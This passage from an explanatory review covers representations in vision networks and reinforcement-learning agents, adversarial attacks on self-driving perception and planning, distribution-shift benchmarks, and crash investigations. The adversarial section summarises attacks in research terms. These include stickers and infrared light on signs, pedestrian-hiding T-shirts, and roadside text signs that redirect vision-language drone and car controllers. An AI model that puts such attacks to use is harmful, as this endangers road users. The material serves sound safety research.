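No weight could be negative, and the method pushed most weights towards zero, so only a few dimensions described each object. It started with 150 dimensions and dropped those that described hardly any objects, leaving 68 for people and 70 for VGG-16. Two raters looked at the images with the highest weights on each dimension, without knowing whether the dimension came from people or a network. They labelled each dimension as semantic (such as "food-related"), visual (such as "round" or "green"), a mixture or unclear.

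Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while many of VGG-16's were visual or mixed. The same difference appeared in four other networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet, CLIP and a ResNet-50 trained without labels using Barlow Twins. The difference was smaller in CLIP, which learns from captions. VGG-16's early layers were the most visual, and its second-to-last layer was the least.

Even network dimensions that seemed to match human ones often covered different things. One of VGG-16's dimensions corresponded to the human dimension for animals, but some animals scored very low on it, while cages and wire mesh scored high. Cages and animals often appear in the same photographs, so a network can reduce its error by using one as a cue for the other. An agent that relied on such a dimension to avoid animals would do badly.

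The ratings involve some judgment, although Mahner and colleagues found a similar pattern when they predicted the dimensions from a language-based representation of the objects' names. The results also depend on how they computed similarity, since a policy trained on top of VGG-16 could give more weight to the network's semantic information.

### What agents group together

An image classifier never acts, so its training contains no information about the effects of actions. An agent trained by trial and error gets that information, but its learning method affects how much of the information shapes its representation. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared two standard methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimization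 (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected.

Both agents learned to find a goal in a simulated maze, which the researchers modelled on one built for mice. The agents saw the maze from above and had encoders of the same design, and both learned to solve the task. Halvagal and colleagues then recorded the representation of every position and compared pairs by the cosine of the angle between them, as DreamSim does. They looked at two kinds of pair:

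- **Symmetric positions** have the same rewards and lead to matching positions once the actions are relabelled, so that "up" in one position might do what "right" does in the other.
- **Same-action positions** have the same best action, wherever they are in the maze.

DQN represented symmetric positions similarly but did little to group same-action positions, while PPO did the opposite. The overlap between the two groupings is too small to explain this, since only 5 per cent of the same-action pairs were also symmetric.

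DQN also reuses old experience, while PPO learns from what its current policy does. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the objective, the researchers trained a third agent with SARSA, which estimates values like DQN but learns from its current policy like PPO. Its representation resembled DQN's. The pattern was less clear in two other tasks, balancing a pole and playing the video game Pong, where they could test only for mirror symmetry.

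PPO's result fits the earlier hypothesis that networks trained only to choose actions merge situations that share the same best action. PPO also estimates values using the same encoder, but Halvagal and colleagues found that these estimates were less accurate than DQN's and had little influence on the representation.

The difference may affect what agents can reuse. When agents were trained on one Atari game and then another, the earlier training raised DQN's final score in five of six pairings, though one gain was negligible, and PPO's in one of six. It greatly lowered DQN's score in the remaining pairing, where the agent moved from Space Invaders, which has left-right symmetry, to Pong, which has top-bottom symmetry. This is weak evidence that the representation caused the better transfer, because each pairing had only three runs and the two methods differ in other ways.

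### Encoders trained before the agent

Many robots use an encoder trained in advance on images alone. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, studied which properties of such an encoder predict how well an agent copes with new situations. They trained 240 encoders to compress images of a robot finger and a cube into ten numbers from which a second network could reconstruct the image. They then froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies on their outputs, each either to touch the cube or to push it to a target. The encoders were trained on cubes of eight colours, but the policies were trained with only four.

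An encoder's accuracy in reconstructing its training images predicted the agent's reward on the four colours that only the encoder had seen, but not on colours that were also new to the encoder. The agent's training reward did not predict its reward on those new colours either. Träuble and colleagues also measured disentanglement, the degree to which each number in the representation tracks one property, such as position or colour. It made no difference among equally informative encoders, though many researchers had hoped it would help.

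The best predictor was how accurately a simple network could read properties such as the cube's position from the encoder's representation of images with unfamiliar colours. Encoders with lower errors on this test tended to produce agents that earned more reward under similar changes, mainly because the cube's position and rotation could still be read from the representation. Träuble and colleagues also used the test to select 50 policies for a real robot. About 80 per cent of these policies brought the finger within 5 centimetres of a green or blue cube, although the policies had been trained only in simulation.

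An encoder trained only on appearance can therefore support good generalization if it happens to keep the information the task depends on. The cube was large and visible, so the encoder had to record its position to reconstruct the image. Reconstructing a street scene gives little weight to a distant traffic light, as does the averaging in LPIPS. The small test also worked because the researchers knew which properties mattered and had labels for them. A driving task has many more such properties, and some may be unknown until a car fails.

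### Appearance, category and consequence

Images that a network treats as alike may not look alike to people. Researchers often say that networks group images by appearance, but this best describes the early layers of image classifiers. Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, tested 16 networks on simple patterns of dots and lines that people see as wholes. Some networks showed similar effects, but only at the last stage of processing, whereas psychologists generally think people group the parts of a scene before they recognize objects.

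Later layers group images more by category, because a classifier reduces its error by giving the same answer to every image with the same label. This can remove distinctions that an agent needs. If red and green lights are both labeled "traffic light", training does not reward the network for separating them, and the more completely it groups by category, the closer together their representations will be.

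Agents trained on reward come closer to grouping situations by consequence, but a situation's value and its best action each leave out part of what follows from acting. Suppose a lorry blocks the road, and the car can safely pass only on the left in one scene and only on the right in another. The two scenes have the same value, but steering left is safe in one and causes a crash in the other. Or suppose the road ahead is clear in two scenes, but in one of them another car is following closely behind. Driving on is best in both, but braking suddenly is dangerous only when the other car is there. To represent that difference, an agent has to learn what happens when it takes actions it normally avoids, and a competent agent has little experience of those.

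## Adversarial inputs in driving

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose to make a system err. In driving research, it is often a sign with stickers on it or a printed pattern beside the road. Ordinary driving may rarely expose the distinctions that a network misses or draws for no reason, but an attacker can search for them. A misread sign makes the car act wrongly only if the error persists through the tracking, planning and control software, so the harm depends on the whole car as well as the network.

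### Two opposite failures

Let f(x) be a model's answer to an image x, and O(x) the right answer, as judged by careful people. If the model is right about x and someone then changes x into x*, the model can fail on x* in two ways.

| Failure | Model's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-based | changes: f(x*) ≠ f(x) | stays the same: O(x*) = O(x) |
| Invariance-based | stays the same: f(x*) = f(x) | changes: O(x*) ≠ O(x) |

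A stop sign with a few stickers on it still means stop, so a car that reads it as a speed limit sign is reacting to a change in appearance that doesn't affect what it should do. A car that drives on towards a wall printed with a picture of the open road makes the opposite error. It treats the wall like a real road because the two look alike, even though driving on would cause a crash.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated an extreme case of the second failure. They built an image classifier that keeps all the information in the picture until its last step, which uses 1,000 numbers and ignores the rest. It classified ordinary photographs about as well as standard networks. They then combined the 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards to produce a picture.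 The picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 categories. A standard ResNet failed in much the same way. Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy training, which, as in gradient starvation, does not push a network to use further cues once it can predict the label.

The same image can be an example of both failures, depending on what it is compared with. If a model classifies a stop sign with stickers on it as a speed-limit sign, it has wrongly split that sign from other stop signs and wrongly merged it with real speed-limit signs.

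### Why training against one failure can worsen the other

The usual defence against sensitivity-based attacks is adversarial training. For each training image x with label y, the method looks for a change Δ, no larger than a limit ε, that makes the model err, and then trains the model to answer y anyway. It tries to minimize

E [ max over |Δ| ≤ ε of 1{ f(x + Δ) ≠ y } ]

where the term in braces counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The label y stays fixed whatever Δ does to the picture. If a change within the limit turns a 3 into a 5, the training teaches the model to go on answering 3.

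Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that no choice of ε, the largest change the defence covers, fully protects a model when a picture with the same right answer as x lies further from x than one with a different right answer. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change to x that alters the right answer. If ε is at most ε*, the defence doesn't cover the further picture, and the model may get it wrong. If ε is larger than ε*, the defence covers a picture whose right answer has changed, and pushes the model to get that one wrong.

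Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing a distance that would solve this is as hard as solving the original task. Such a distance would place every picture with the same right answer as x closer to x than every picture with a different one. Anyone who had it could therefore label any new picture by finding the nearest of a few labelled examples.

The researchers tested the argument on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One published model came with a proof that it would keep the correct label on at least 87 per cent of test images, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. The model's labels for the edited images matched people's only 12 per cent of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label, which no longer matched the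 digit people saw.

The team also made digits that differed from the originals in about 25 pixels. When people saw a new digit, an undefended network agreed with them 80 per cent of the time, while one trained to resist small changes in pixel distance agreed 27 per cent of the time. Networks trained against larger changes did worse on such tests. Jacobsen (2019) had also reported this effect in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Rotating and shifting the training images helped, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

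MNIST images are far simpler than street scenes. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness to such changes. They expected the same trade-off to appear in harder tasks once defences for those tasks improved.

### What a limit on distance assumes

Attacks and defences with a distance limit are based on the assumption that nearby inputs should get the same answer. The limit may apply to pixel distance or to a perceptual metric such as LPIPS. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested how visible adversarial changes are by asking people whether an original and an altered image looked different. People called 8 per cent of the pairs different when pixel distance was limited to 600 (with brightness measured from 0 to 255), and 51 per cent when the limit was 2,400.

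Neither the size of a change nor its visibility settles whether the right action has changed. Suppose a distant traffic light fills a square of 6 by 6 pixels and turns from pure red to pure green. Each of the 36 pixels loses 255 units of red and gains 255 of green, so the pixel distance between the two images is

√(36 × 2 × 255²) ≈ 2,164

which is within the larger limit. A network that had fully learned to ignore changes of that size would ignore the light. Training in 2020 fell far short of this, since attacks at the limit of 2,400 still succeeded 88.5 per cent of the time against a classifier trained to resist them.

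Scenes A and C show the problem with larger objects. A metric that agrees with people would probably place the sunny road (A) closer to the printed wall (C) than to the wet road (B). Suppose C is 0.1 from A and B is 0.6 from A, and a defence guarantees that the agent will drive on, as it does in A, in every scene within the distance limit.

| Limit around A | Printed wall (C) | Wet road (B) |
|---|---|---|
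| 0.05 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 0.2 | guaranteed to crash | no guarantee |
| 0.7 | guaranteed to crash | guaranteed to drive on, correctly |

Any limit wide enough to protect the agent in the rain also makes it hit the wall. Researchers use narrow limits, and a photograph of a real printed wall would probably fall outside them, so the agent would have no guarantee in either scene.

Limits based on human vision have a further weakness because a camera may detect things that people cannot see. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) misled sign classifiers with near-infrared light, which changes the camera's image but is invisible to people. They tested 12 models on two signs from up to 20 metres away, with high success rates, but did not test commercial cars.

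Other attacks are easy to see. *CHAI* (2025) tested signs with readable text on systems that use large vision-language models to decide what a drone or car should do. The signs changed the systems' decisions in up to 93 per cent of cases, and printed versions also affected a small robotic vehicle. Such signs change the image far more than any sensible distance limit would allow, but the right action is usually the same as before, because text that somebody has put up by the road has no authority over the car.

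### From stickers to commercial cars

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (first version 2017, conference version 2018) describes the best-known early experiment, in which researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the wrong answer they wanted in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car.

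Other researchers doubted that this would matter on the road. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that a car would misread such a sign only from a small range of distances and would read it correctly for most of its approach. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) distinguished a classifier, which labels a picture of a sign, from a detector, which also has to find the sign in the scene. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on the sign recognition of a commercial car.

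In February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) presented a broader study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tested four recent car models from leading brands in the United States against three published methods of hiding a sign from a detector. The cars' software is secret, so the team prepared each attack on two publicly available detectors before trying it on the cars. With stop signs and 25 mph signs, this gave 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. Two worked in all three runs and the other 28 never did, an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. The average in the original papers was 51.6 per cent when researchers tried the attacks on models they had not prepared them for.

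Part of the explanation may be memory. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, and kept it in memory for at least a minute, until they had driven past the place where it stood. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. To plant a false sign, it has to work only once. If the approach contains m such moments and the attack succeeds in each with probability p, then

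chance of hiding a sign = pᵐ

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If p is 50 per cent and there are five moments, the chance is 3 per cent for hiding and 97 per cent for planting. Averaging over video frames, as earlier studies did, would give 50 per cent for both.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car fooled had it. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own networks probably mattered too. Both successful attacks involved stop signs, and the car they fooled read altered speed-limit signs correctly.

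The test may also make hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road, because the cars drove at only 5 mph for safety. Suppose a car can see a sign from 30 metres away and needs one second to remember it, and an attack succeeds in 80 per cent of those seconds. The formulas then give these chances:

| Speed | Seconds in view | Hiding a sign | Planting a false sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 13.4 | 5% | over 99% |
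| 30 mph | 2.2 | 61% | 97% |

The formulas treat each second as independent, which exaggerates the difference, but a faster car does get fewer chances to see the sign.

A later test of false signs had much higher success rates. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) made pictures that resembled logos or street art but that detectors classified as traffic signs. Two commercial cars displayed the false sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning of children crossing, in 97 per cent of runs, with ten runs for each position and type of sign. The memory formulas predict that this rate would be higher than the earlier test's 6.67 per cent, but the two teams also used different attacks and cars.

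Ma and colleagues also found that people and detectors relied on different parts of a stop sign. People recognized a stop sign in 19 per cent of pictures that lacked the sign's text, and the detector did in 82 per cent. In pictures that lacked the sign's shape, people recognized 35 per cent and the detector 62 per cent. The text tells a driver what to do, but the detector can find most signs by their shape and colour, which an attacker can reproduce without the text.

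### From a misread sign to the car's behaviour

Both teams judged success by the car's display, which doesn't show whether the car would brake. A closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it sees next, comes closer to showing this. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed stop signs on a real road and measured how often detectors missed them at each distance. They then put those error rates into a driving simulator with a complete system for tracking, planning and control.

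The most effective of the existing attacks hid the stop sign from the detector in 71 per cent of cases, averaged over distance, but no simulated car ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The tracker, which links detections from one frame to the next, keeps an object for a while after the detector loses it. One attack worked best further away, where missing the sign did no harm. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector still found the sign in 90 per cent of frames, and a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop.

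The same tracker gave much less protection against attacks designed for the whole driving system. Cars ran the stop sign in about 70 per cent of trials, averaged over the detectors and speeds at which they never missed a normal sign. When a pedestrian wore a T-shirt from an existing attack, printed with a pattern that hides the wearer from the detector, cars hit the pedestrian in 47 per cent of trials. With a T-shirt designed for the whole system, they did so in 82 per cent.

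Timing matters for false signs as well. In a simulation by Ma and colleagues, their false stop signs stopped the car in all ten runs, while three earlier kinds never did. One of the earlier signs fooled the detector only within about 15 metres, too late to affect the car's decision. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), altered stop signs delayed a simulated car's automatic braking enough that it passed the sign before it could stop, so they did not have to stay hidden for the whole approach.

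The planner and controller can also correct some kinds of error. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, put printed patterns in front of three camera-based agents in CARLA, a driving simulator. Patterns meant to stop the car worked on all three. Patterns meant to steer it out of its lane changed the network's predicted direction in two agents, TCP and NEAT, but both cars stayed in lane. If TCP's network points too far away from the next GPS point on the route, a rule steers the car towards that point instead. TCP left its lane only when the researchers switched this rule off. NEAT has a similar rule but stayed in lane even without it, probably because of the controller that turns its planned path into steering commands.

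The route gives these agents an independent check on direction, but not on whether the road ahead is clear, which may be why the attacks still caused false stops. The experiment covered only two places in one simulated town. Wong and colleagues calculated that TCP's rule alone would make steering attacks impossible in at least 30 per cent of the town.

Some newer planners compute a path directly from sensor data, with fewer stages at which a mistake could be caught. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed patterns on four such planners using recorded drives. For one of them, the share of cases with too little time left before a collision rose from 4.9 to 22.8 per cent. Random patterns did not change collision rates on the one drive examined more closely. Because the drives were recordings, the test could not show whether the car would have recovered once its sensors registered the results of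 its first mistake.

*SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on the sensors of autonomous vehicles, found that tracking and motion prediction can amplify errors from the earlier detection stage. A tracker that keeps following a real sign when the detector misses it for a few frames may keep following a false one in the same way.

A map or a second sensor can help if it has the missing information and the attack doesn't affect it. For example, a map that records a stop sign could make up for a camera that misses it. But Wang, Xie and colleagues checked 13 brands with sign recognition and, for 12 of them, found no evidence that the car combines its camera with another source to read signs. Lidar would detect the wall in scene C, but it measures distance, so it helps little in reading a painted sign. Distance estimates from cameras are less independent of the original fault than lidar measurements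 are. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how black and white stripes can make a camera-based system misjudge an obstacle's distance.

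## Natural changes of scene in driving

Drivers are far more likely to encounter closed lanes, fallen branches and animals on the road than a doctored stop sign. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it encounters in use. It can occur without an attacker, and it can expose the same mismatch between how a scene looks and what follows from acting in it. The cause of a failure is harder to find than after an attack, because an ordinary change of scene usually alters many things at once.

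### Why good driving on familiar routes proves little

Suppose that in a car's training drives, warning signs and obstacles at roadworks always appeared together, with the sign first. One network might learn to steer around the obstacle, and another to change lanes at the sign.

| Obstacle in lane | Warning sign | Network that uses the obstacle | Network that uses the sign | Found on familiar routes |
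|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | changes lane | changes lane | yes |
| no | no | keeps lane | keeps lane | yes |
| yes | no | changes lane | hits the obstacle | no |
| no | yes | keeps lane | changes lane for nothing | no |

Both networks drive identically in the first two rows, so they get the same score there. A test result favours one explanation over another only if the two predict it with different probabilities:

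odds after the test = odds before × P(result | obstacle cue) / P(result | sign cue)

On familiar routes the fraction is 1, so a thousand more of them would not change the odds. The networks differ only in the last two rows. When the sign is missing, the network that relies on it wrongly separates the blocked lane from familiar blocked lanes. When the sign is present but nothing blocks the lane, the same network wrongly groups the clear lane with a blocked one.

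*Fail2Drive* points out that tests in the CARLA simulator mostly reuse the scenarios on which the models trained. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) had already measured how much a familiar town can help in *PlanT 2.0*, where they trained a driving model with and without data from the town used for CARLA's official validation routes. The model scored 28.6 with those data and 13.4 without them. Part of the gap may arise because removing the town made the training data less varied, since almost 40 per cent of the data came from there.

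Testing a car on unfamiliar routes doesn't identify the cue either, because the car may fail on a new route when the bend is tighter or the traffic heavier. A paired test rules out these explanations by having the car drive the same road twice in the same traffic, with only one thing changed between runs.

### Fail2Drive's results

*Fail2Drive* contains 200 routes in 100 pairs. The routes average 219 metres, short enough to trace a failure to a single event. The changed routes cover 17 new classes of scenario, such as an animal crossing in place of a pedestrian or a car parked at an odd angle. Models must not be trained on any of them. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models and averaged three evaluations of each. The success rate is the percentage of routes a model solved correctly.

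| Model | Input | Success, familiar | Success, changed | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0% |
| Orion | six cameras, with a language model | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | one camera, with a vision-language model | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2% |
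| PlanT 2.0 | list of objects and a road map | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8% |

The average relative drop is 22.8 per cent, or 15 percentage points. PlanT 2.0 did best on the familiar routes but fell behind TransFuser++ on the changed ones.

The changed routes were solvable: a rule-based driver that reads the simulator's internal state solved 97.0 per cent of the familiar routes and 95.3 per cent of the changed ones. This result doesn't show that rules generalize better than learning, because the researchers had extended the driver's rules to cover the new scenarios.

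For a closer analysis, they combined the success rate (SR) with CARLA's driving score (DS), which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and broken rules. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

combined score = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

They restricted this analysis to the four models that scored above 70 on familiar routes. Percentage changes mean little for the weaker models. UniAD, for example, improved by 84 per cent on the routes that required steering around something, but only to a score of 13.0 out of 100. The table gives the average change for the four stronger models.

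| What the changed route requires | Average change in combined score |
|---|---|
| An action rarely seen in training, such as stopping to wait at a blocked road | −53.6% |
| Steering around an unfamiliar obstacle or layout | −33.6% |
| Slowing or stopping for something unfamiliar | −7.2% |
| Driving on as normal past something irrelevant | −4.4% |

### Unfamiliar obstacles and the printed road

The hardest steering task used large, plainly visible obstacles that CARLA's standard scenarios do not contain. Many of them came from the same source as the simulator's usual objects. HiP-AD, PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo each scored between 11 and 12, and TransFuser++ scored 22.8. In one case the obstacle stood out in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the network did not mark any object there.

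This is wrong splitting, because a blocked lane calls for the same manoeuvre whatever is blocking it, but the models had learned to make that manoeuvre only for certain obstacles. Even removing the main warning sign from the standard roadworks lowered TransFuser++'s score from 33.2 to 0 and SimLingo's from 75.7 to 56.1. SimLingo has no lidar, so Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest that TransFuser++ had come to depend on the pattern that the usual roadworks make in lidar data.

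Scene C, the wall printed with a road, tests for wrong merging. The wall blocks the whole road, and the car has to wait 60 seconds for the wall to disappear. In four of the five cases, the wall shows a full-size picture of a road. All four models scored about 100 on the paired routes and 0 with the wall. SimLingo showed the clearest sign of wrong merging when its planned path followed the road in the picture in one run. It also detected a vehicle in the picture.

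The picture cannot fully explain the failures, however. The benchmark's other wall design is plain brick, and a combined score of 0 means that no model solved any wall route. PlanT 2.0 receives no camera image, so no picture could have misled it. In another run, SimLingo reacted to the wall but changed lanes and crashed. The combined score is 0 whenever the success rate is 0, so it does not distinguish a car that drives on at full speed from one that swerves too late.

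The models probably failed partly because they lacked practice in stopping and waiting, which the roads blocked by trucks or hay bales also require. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5 per cent of its score on those roads. TransFuser++ lost only 26.7 per cent, so it could often deal with a blocked road, and something about the wall itself must have made it fail every time. The cause could be the printed picture in its camera image or the unfamiliar flat surface in its lidar data. The pairs can't separate these causes because each wall route is paired with an open road. Pairing a printed wall with a brick wall of the same size would isolate the effect of the picture, but only for a model that can stop for the brick wall.

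Some failures involved misclassifying road users. In one scenario, a group of pedestrians walks along the car's lane, and the car has to stay behind them or pass safely. SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87 per cent of runs. Its text output often described a car or cyclist that was not there, so it seems to have misclassified the pedestrians as the kind of traffic it had learned to follow.

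### Where the models coped

The drop was only 7.2 per cent when the car needed to slow or stop. When animals replaced pedestrians, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, which have long legs somewhat like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. Braking may have transferred better than steering around things because training includes many different reasons to brake, such as pedestrians, other cars, signs and lights, whereas roadworks in CARLA nearly always have the same layout.

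Stickers and snow on stop signs made no difference to three of the four models. SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6 to 33 per cent of scenarios, but the model still recognized the signs. CARLA penalized it for stopping too far from the line. A lower score therefore does not always mean that a model has misread the scene.

In another test, a vehicle crosses a junction when the agent has right of way. In CARLA's standard version, that vehicle is always an emergency vehicle. When an ordinary car replaced it, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided more often, although the danger was the same.

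The models rarely overreacted to things that did not matter, such as roadworks beside the road, crowds on the pavement, or a picture of a child on an advertisement. Scores on these routes ranged from 82 to 94, and HiP-AD scored slightly higher than it did on the paired familiar routes. The scores probably understate the overreaction, because a car can slow down unnecessarily and still complete its route. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 both drove about 10 per cent slower.

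### PlanT 2.0 and familiar arrangements

If the problems in these tests came only from how things look, a model that receives no images should avoid them. PlanT 2.0 is close to such a model. The simulator gives it the exact position, size, direction, speed and type of each nearby object, plus a simple, error-free overhead map of the roads. The model learned to drive by imitating a rule-based driver.

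This kind of input is easy to edit. Gerstenecker and colleagues moved or removed individual objects in recorded scenes and compared the paths that PlanT 2.0 planned. When they moved roadworks from the car's lane to the opposite lane, the model still planned a path around their original position. It also changed its path for roadworks beside the road on the right. When the researchers left the roadworks in the car's lane but removed the cones, the model planned a path straight into the large warning sign.

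*Fail2Drive* confirmed these results in closed-loop tests. Without the cones, PlanT 2.0's score at the roadworks fell from 100 to 0. It also swerved widely around a mailbox that stood on the centre line, roughly where a cone would have been.

PlanT 2.0's dependence on cones produced both kinds of error. It treated roadworks in the next lane as if they were in its own, and it failed to treat roadworks without cones like those with them. This dependence probably arose because the only static obstacles in the training data came from roadworks, so the model could predict the expert's lane change from the cones without working out whether anything blocked the lane.

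Two further tests showed that the planned speed also depended on the car's own position. In four scenes where oncoming traffic kept the car from passing an obstacle, the researchers turned the car on the spot. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, although the traffic was still coming. The expert driver in the training data had pulled out only when the road was clear, so an angled car indicated that the road was clear.

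In the other test, a parked vehicle was about to pull out. PlanT 2.0 planned lower speeds as the researchers placed it closer to the vehicle, but when the gap was less than 6 metres, it planned to drive at 36 km/h, which would have caused a collision. In training, the parked vehicle had never pulled out so late.

It is clearer to keep "appearance" for how a scene looks, and to treat familiar arrangements of objects as a separate kind of pattern that a representation can follow because it went with the right action in training. PlanT 2.0 relied on a row of cones much as an image classifier can rely on texture, but the difference between the two affects the repair. An encoder can safely discard the colour of a building but not the position of a cone. PlanT 2.0 already had that position exactly, so a car with perfect vision could still make the same mistakes.

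Gerstenecker and colleagues expect that more varied obstacles and less rigid demonstrations would reduce these errors, but they did not retrain the model to test this. They also chose the edited scenes by hand, so the tests show that the errors occur but not how common they are.

### Planners moved to new cities

CARLA's scenarios are artificial, and their repetition may encourage shortcuts that richer data would not. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested planners trained on nuPlan, a dataset of real traffic recordings from North America and Singapore. It converted drone recordings from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco into 1,182 new scenarios with many more pedestrians and cyclists. Like PlanT 2.0, these planners receive objects and maps, not camera images.

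The table shows results when the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Overall scores run from 0 to 100. Progress compares how far the planner drove with how far the recorded human driver did. The last column gives the percentage of scenarios in which the planner was not at fault for any collision.

| Planner | How it works | nuPlan score | Score in new cities | Progress in new cities | No at-fault collision in new cities |
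|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50.2 | 89.3 |
| PlanTF | imitation of human drivers | 84.3 | 34.0 | 36.2 | 86.0 |
| PLUTO | imitation, corrected by rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 39.1 | 89.0 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 48.7 | 78.9 |
| CaRL | trial and error with a reward | 93.9 | 72.6 | 83.3 | 89.3 |

The planners perform similarly on the nuPlan test but not in the new cities. Not all of the drop comes from what they learned in training. PDM-Closed follows fixed rules, so it cannot have learned a shortcut, yet it still lost 44.8 points. The three imitation planners lost between 5.5 and 11.4 points more. If PDM-Closed's loss measures how much harder the new scenarios are, that difficulty also explains most of the imitation planners' loss. This is only a rough estimate, because engineers may have tuned the rules to suit traffic like nuPlan's.

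The collision figures also suggest a different kind of failure from the one in CARLA, where models faced with something new tended to keep driving. Only Diffusion Planner was clearly at fault in collisions more often than the others. PlanTF and PLUTO mostly failed by making too little progress, covering less than a fifth of the human driver's distance in nearly half of the scenarios.

The simulation may have caused some of the failures. When other vehicles reacted to the planner instead of repeating their recorded movements, PLUTO's score in the new cities rose from 36.7 to 63.0. Canevaro and colleagues also relaxed several scoring limits for the new cities, because the original limits reduced the recorded human drivers' score from about 90 to 65. The looser limits make the comparison with nuPlan inexact and probably make the drops look smaller.

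CaRL lost only 21.3 points. Its training included the results of its own mistakes, but its reward also closely resembled the benchmark's scoring, and Canevaro and colleagues could not separate these two influences. They also did not separate the effects of new road layouts, denser crowds and local driving habits, which all changed together, though paired routes would make this possible.

CaRL was also the most robust when the researchers disturbed the steering and acceleration. With the strongest slowly varying disturbance, its score on nuPlan fell from 93.9 to 87.1, while PlanTF's fell from 84.3 to 42.7. Small errors can carry a car into positions that a human driver would have avoided, and a planner trained only on human driving has few examples of how to recover from them.

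### What investigations of real cars can establish

On public roads nobody can repeat an event with one thing changed, so investigators must reconstruct its cause from sensor data, software records and the maker's account. The best-known early case is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software kept changing her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path. The software's designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

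The software's prediction of what would happen next depended on the object's category. A person, a bicycle and an unknown object crossing the lane are all reasons to brake, so uncertainty about the label need not have mattered. The NTSB nevertheless gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

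More recent cases concern Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet. They show particular errors, but they are weak evidence of how safe its cars are overall. Waymo puts its cars' rate of serious crashes 95 per cent below that of human drivers, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

### School buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for school buses drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing or their stop arms were still out. Waymo explained the fault in a filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars' software includes a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. An update in August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After the update, the software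 sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car.

If this account is right, the car recognized the bus but misjudged what would follow from waiting, and perceptual similarity had little to do with the error. But the account is Waymo's own and covers only the events the company traced to this behaviour, including 12 traffic citations. Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025 and reported no collisions.

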